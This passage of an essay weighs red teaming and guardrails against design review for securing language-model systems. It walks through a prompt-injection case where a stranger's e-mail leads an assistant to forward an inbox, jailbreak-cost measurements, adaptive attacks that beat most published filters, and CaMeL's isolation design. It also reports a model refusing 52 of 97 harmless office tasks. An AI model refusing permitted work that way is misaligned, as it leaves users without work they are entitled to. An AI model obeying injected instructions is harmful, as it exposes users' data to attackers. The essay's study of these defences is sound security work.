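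Assurance would cover parts of a system that red teams and benchmarks miss, because reviewers could ask about the data and the design as well as the model's answers. But McGraw's objection to clean test results largely applies to assurance too, since a company can adopt every practice in BSIMM and still ship an insecure product.

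## What defenders of red teaming and guardrails answer, and what the evidence shows

McGraw's argument works against anyone who treats a clean test as proof of security, but Microsoft's red team does not treat tests that way. By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products that use generative AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's job as finding risks, which the product teams then have to fix. It states that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete" and that the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

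They also work more like McGraw than his remarks about red teaming suggest. They start from the harm a product could do in use and work backwards to the ways somebody might cause it. Some of their tests involve no attacker. For example, the team has posed as a distressed person talking to a chatbot, and has asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses to see which sex it gave them. In another operation, it found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems. The product's engineers patched the component and also isolated it from the network, which is the kind of design change McGraw wants.

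NIST's Apostol Vassilev made a similar case at a meeting near Washington in April 2026. According to *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026), he accepted that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. He concluded that companies have to keep updating their guardrails, use their own red teams to find new attacks before outsiders do, and prepare to recover from attacks that succeed. He hopes this will eventually make new attacks difficult and costly to find. McGraw criticised benchmarks at the same meeting, as BIML did in print the next month.

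Vassilev is proposing penetrate and patch as a permanent routine, in which the company tries to find flaws before attackers do. McGraw and Viega's old objection that patches often go unapplied is weaker here, because a company that hosts its own model can update a filter for every customer at once, but it can still block only the attacks it knows about.

The defenders' best argument is that a trained model has no design anyone can read. An analyst can diagram the system around it, but the model's behaviour depends on learned parameters that nobody can check line by line. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a set of 97 harmless office tasks. It refused 52 of them, perhaps because the tasks came from a well-known security benchmark. A diagram of the system would not have predicted those refusals. Customers who rent a foundation model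 can't inspect its training data either, so until vendors disclose more, testing provides most of the evidence they can get.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft admit that when testing finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, they have little insight into why it does so or which other prompts would do the same.

### One hostile e-mail

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read and send e-mail. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages and forward anything operational to the chief of staff. One message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The assistant receives both the employee's request and the stranger's message as text, and it may act on both. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use cases much like this one.

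A red team would send the assistant messages like this and report that it forwarded the mail. A good report would also include how often this happened and identify the likely attacker, the weakness and the damage. The company would then know that the problem is real, but not which other messages would work.

A filter would read each incoming message and hold back any that seem to give the assistant orders. But ordinary office mail is full of instructions, such as a request to send a signed form to accounts, so a filter strict enough to stop attacks also removes messages the employee needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which an agent has to follow helpful instructions that it meets along the way. Two of the filters tested were so bad at telling helpful instructions from hostile ones that the agents completed almost none of the tasks.

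A design review would start with the path the attack takes. Strangers can write to the inbox, the assistant reads the inbox, and the assistant can send mail to anybody. The reviewer asks whether the assistant needs all of this access. If the employee only wants a summary, the assistant doesn't need permission to send mail. If it has to forward mail, ordinary software outside the model can limit the recipients to company addresses, or ask the employee to approve any other address. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who recommend restrictions of this general kind and think the security is worth the loss of flexibility.

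The stranger's message may still fool the model after these changes, but the model can no longer send the inbox to the stranger. However, the assistant might repeat the hostile instruction in its summary, and the employee might follow it. The review also can't measure how often such messages fool the model. The company would want to know that before making everyone approve recipients, and it needs the red team to find out.

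### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has built a narrower measure than the AI security meter that BIML thinks is impossible. It puts a price on getting past a model's safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four developers' flagship models in June and July 2026. They looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They randomly combined known techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They then screened all 1,500 in stages against 360 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology.

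| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

These differences are far too large to be noise, and they count against the view that safeguards make no difference. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attributes the best results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, although the comparison cannot show which layer was responsible. The method can also show where a developer's safeguards have not improved. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it did no better in the other four fields.

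Zero successes are weaker evidence than high success rates. By the earlier calculation for clean test runs, zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 percent. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 working combinations could remain. The automated graders also missed 23.6 percent of the successes that human graders found. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76 percent, barely enough to count as universal.

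Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target, which they say can work particularly well against the best-defended models. They also tested only chat, so their results don't show whether any of the four models would forward the inbox.

They write that failing shows a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art, but passing does not guarantee that the model is secure. The leaderboard is therefore a badness-ometer, to use Arce and McGraw's word, but a good one, because it also measures how bad each model is in dollars, which a company could use to choose between vendors. BIML's claim about security meters still holds because it concerns whole systems, but BIML's advice would leave the same company with no way to compare the four models.

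### Whether filters hold

The best evidence on attackers who adapt comes from the research field that McGraw criticised. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adjusted their methods to each one and had plenty of computing power. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attackers beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. Four of the defences were filters, and the attackers beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time.

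Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust. McGraw said this first and has been saying it since 2004, but the paper supplied the measurements, by attacking defences. Its 14 authors include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as the attack researchers Carlini and Tramèr.

The study also supports red teaming. More than 500 people competed to break some of the defences. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded every time. A company that gave up human red teaming would probably miss faults that attackers could find.

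These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. The adaptive attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence scores, and they mostly faced single defences, whereas a large developer runs several at once. FAR.AI's attackers worked from a fixed list. Together, the two studies suggest that good safeguards stop people who try known tricks but may not stop someone with skill and time. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited", which is about right. That assessment is consistent with McGraw's view that companies should not rely on filters, but it gives no reason to remove them.

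Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *AutoDojo* with ten defences against prompt injection. Many looked stronger in fixed tests than they were, but some that restrict what the whole system can do still gave protection when the attacker adapted.

### Whether design does better

CaMeL is the best-known defence of that last kind. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It builds on his 2023 proposal to split the assistant into two models: a privileged model that receives the user's request and can use tools such as e-mail, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted text but cannot use any tools.

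Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last e-mail and send him a reminder. The privileged model plans the steps without access to the e-mail, so a hostile message can't add a step. But the quarantined model has to read the message to find the address. A hostile message could make it return the attacker's address, and Willison's original design would then send the reminder there.

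CaMeL closes this gap in three steps:

1. The privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program, which fetches the e-mail, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. It therefore knows that the address came from an untrusted e-mail.
3. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

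CaMeL does not depend on anyone recognising a hostile message. Willison thinks this is its great advantage over filters, which always miss some attacks. CaMeL is also a fair example of two principles in BIML's first report, least privilege and compartmentalisation.

CaMeL's protections make an agent less useful, and estimates of how much vary widely. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's completion rate at 67 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a "utility collapse" with CaMeL's policy checks switched on, though the checks blocked every attack. The last two papers promote rival systems, so their authors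 had little reason to maximize CaMeL's performance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues are less likely to be unfair to CaMeL, since one of them helped create it. They tested it with five models in systems where one agent assigns work to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

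Most of CaMeL's average security improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, and only 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. In this test, the strongest models therefore lost a good deal of usefulness for very little extra security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks were fixed, and that other researchers using adaptive attacks have broken every leading model they tried. A company that accepts this warning would use CaMeL for its guarantee, which should hold even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Whether that guarantee is worth losing 13 points of usefulness depends on what the agent can do. The loss is easier to justify for an agent that moves money than for one that drafts replies.

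The guarantee does not carry over from one agent to the next, because text that one agent treats as untrusted data can reach another as part of its instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack, then changed the design so that data and instructions travel separately. No attack succeeded after that, but the task completion rate fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average. People also have to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests start to approve everything. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL does badly when an agent can't plan its work in advance. All 60 of their tasks are of this kind, compared with only 6 of the 97 in AgentDojo, the usual test. AgentDojo therefore probably overstates how well CaMeL works.

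More importantly, CaMeL treats the user as trusted. It can protect the employee from a stranger's e-mail, but it can't stop a user from getting help with a weapon, because the harm is in the text of the reply and no tool is involved. Developers still depend mainly on training and filters to prevent that kind of misuse, which is the problem FAR.AI measured.

CaMeL is good evidence for McGraw's view that design can remove a problem that patching cannot. It does not support his claim that attack researchers did not go on to address design, since five of its ten authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the study that broke the 12 defences.

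### Critics who fit neither side

Some of the harshest critics of guardrails are people who attack systems for a living. David Brauchler, a penetration tester at the security firm NCC Group, told the Black Hat conference in 2025 that every guardrail "can and will be bypassed". In his slides, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, he imagines that engineers had responded to the first websites by inventing a firewall to filter web traffic, and had then relied on it while the sites grew more complicated. He thinks companies have treated AI this way. He keeps guardrails as an extra layer but wants the architecture to provide the main protection, so that a model exposed to untrusted data can't read or change anything sensitive.

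Brauchler also has a partial answer to the argument that nobody can read a model's design. He asks reviewers to replace every model in the diagram with an attacker and work out what damage the attacker could do. For the e-mail assistant, the reviewer would ask what a criminal could do with its permissions, which can be answered without knowing the model's parameters. The exercise doesn't show how likely the model is to misbehave, and it helps little when the danger is in what the model writes. But it makes design review possible for customers who rent a model.

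Sander Schulhoff ran the first large prompt injection competition and co-wrote the 12-defence study. He argues that automated red-teaming tools always find something wrong, so a vendor can alarm a customer with the results and then sell a guardrail that doesn't work. He advises testing the connections between the model and other software, where bad permissions cause the damage. He thinks testing the model alone makes sense only for the company that built it. Schulhoff sells red-teaming courses and services himself. His claim that guardrails don't even discourage attackers rests on competitions, whose entrants had come to break things. FAR.AI's prices suggest that good safeguards are a real obstacle to less committed attackers.

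Schulhoff and McGraw disagree about how much traditional security knowledge helps. Schulhoff says "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", and would rather hire an AI researcher than a traditional security expert. Yet most of his practical advice, such as restricting permissions and isolating untrusted code, is traditional security.

The organisers of DEF CON, whose 2023 exercise had so annoyed McGraw, also became critics. In their Hackers' Almanack (2025), Sven Cattell, who leads the convention's AI Village, argued that the public cannot properly red-team a model when the documentation of its intended behaviour is so fragmented. A tester who doesn't know what the model is supposed to do can't be sure what counts as a fault. Cattell's complaint is about missing specifications, so it applies to McGraw's reviewers as much as to the hackers. The Almanack proposed borrowing from the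 system that software security uses to record and share known vulnerabilities, which would mean collecting more faults, but in a more orderly way.

Katharine Jarmul, a specialist in privacy and machine learning, listed guardrails, one-time red teaming and risk taxonomies among five myths of AI security in a 2025 keynote that InfoQ reported. She said taxonomies overwhelm companies with hundreds of risks and possible remedies. She was talking about lists from NIST and others, but her objection could also apply to BIML's 81 risks for language models. She wants people from security, privacy, product, finance and other teams to decide together which threats matter to their own company, and then combine threat modelling with continuous red teaming.
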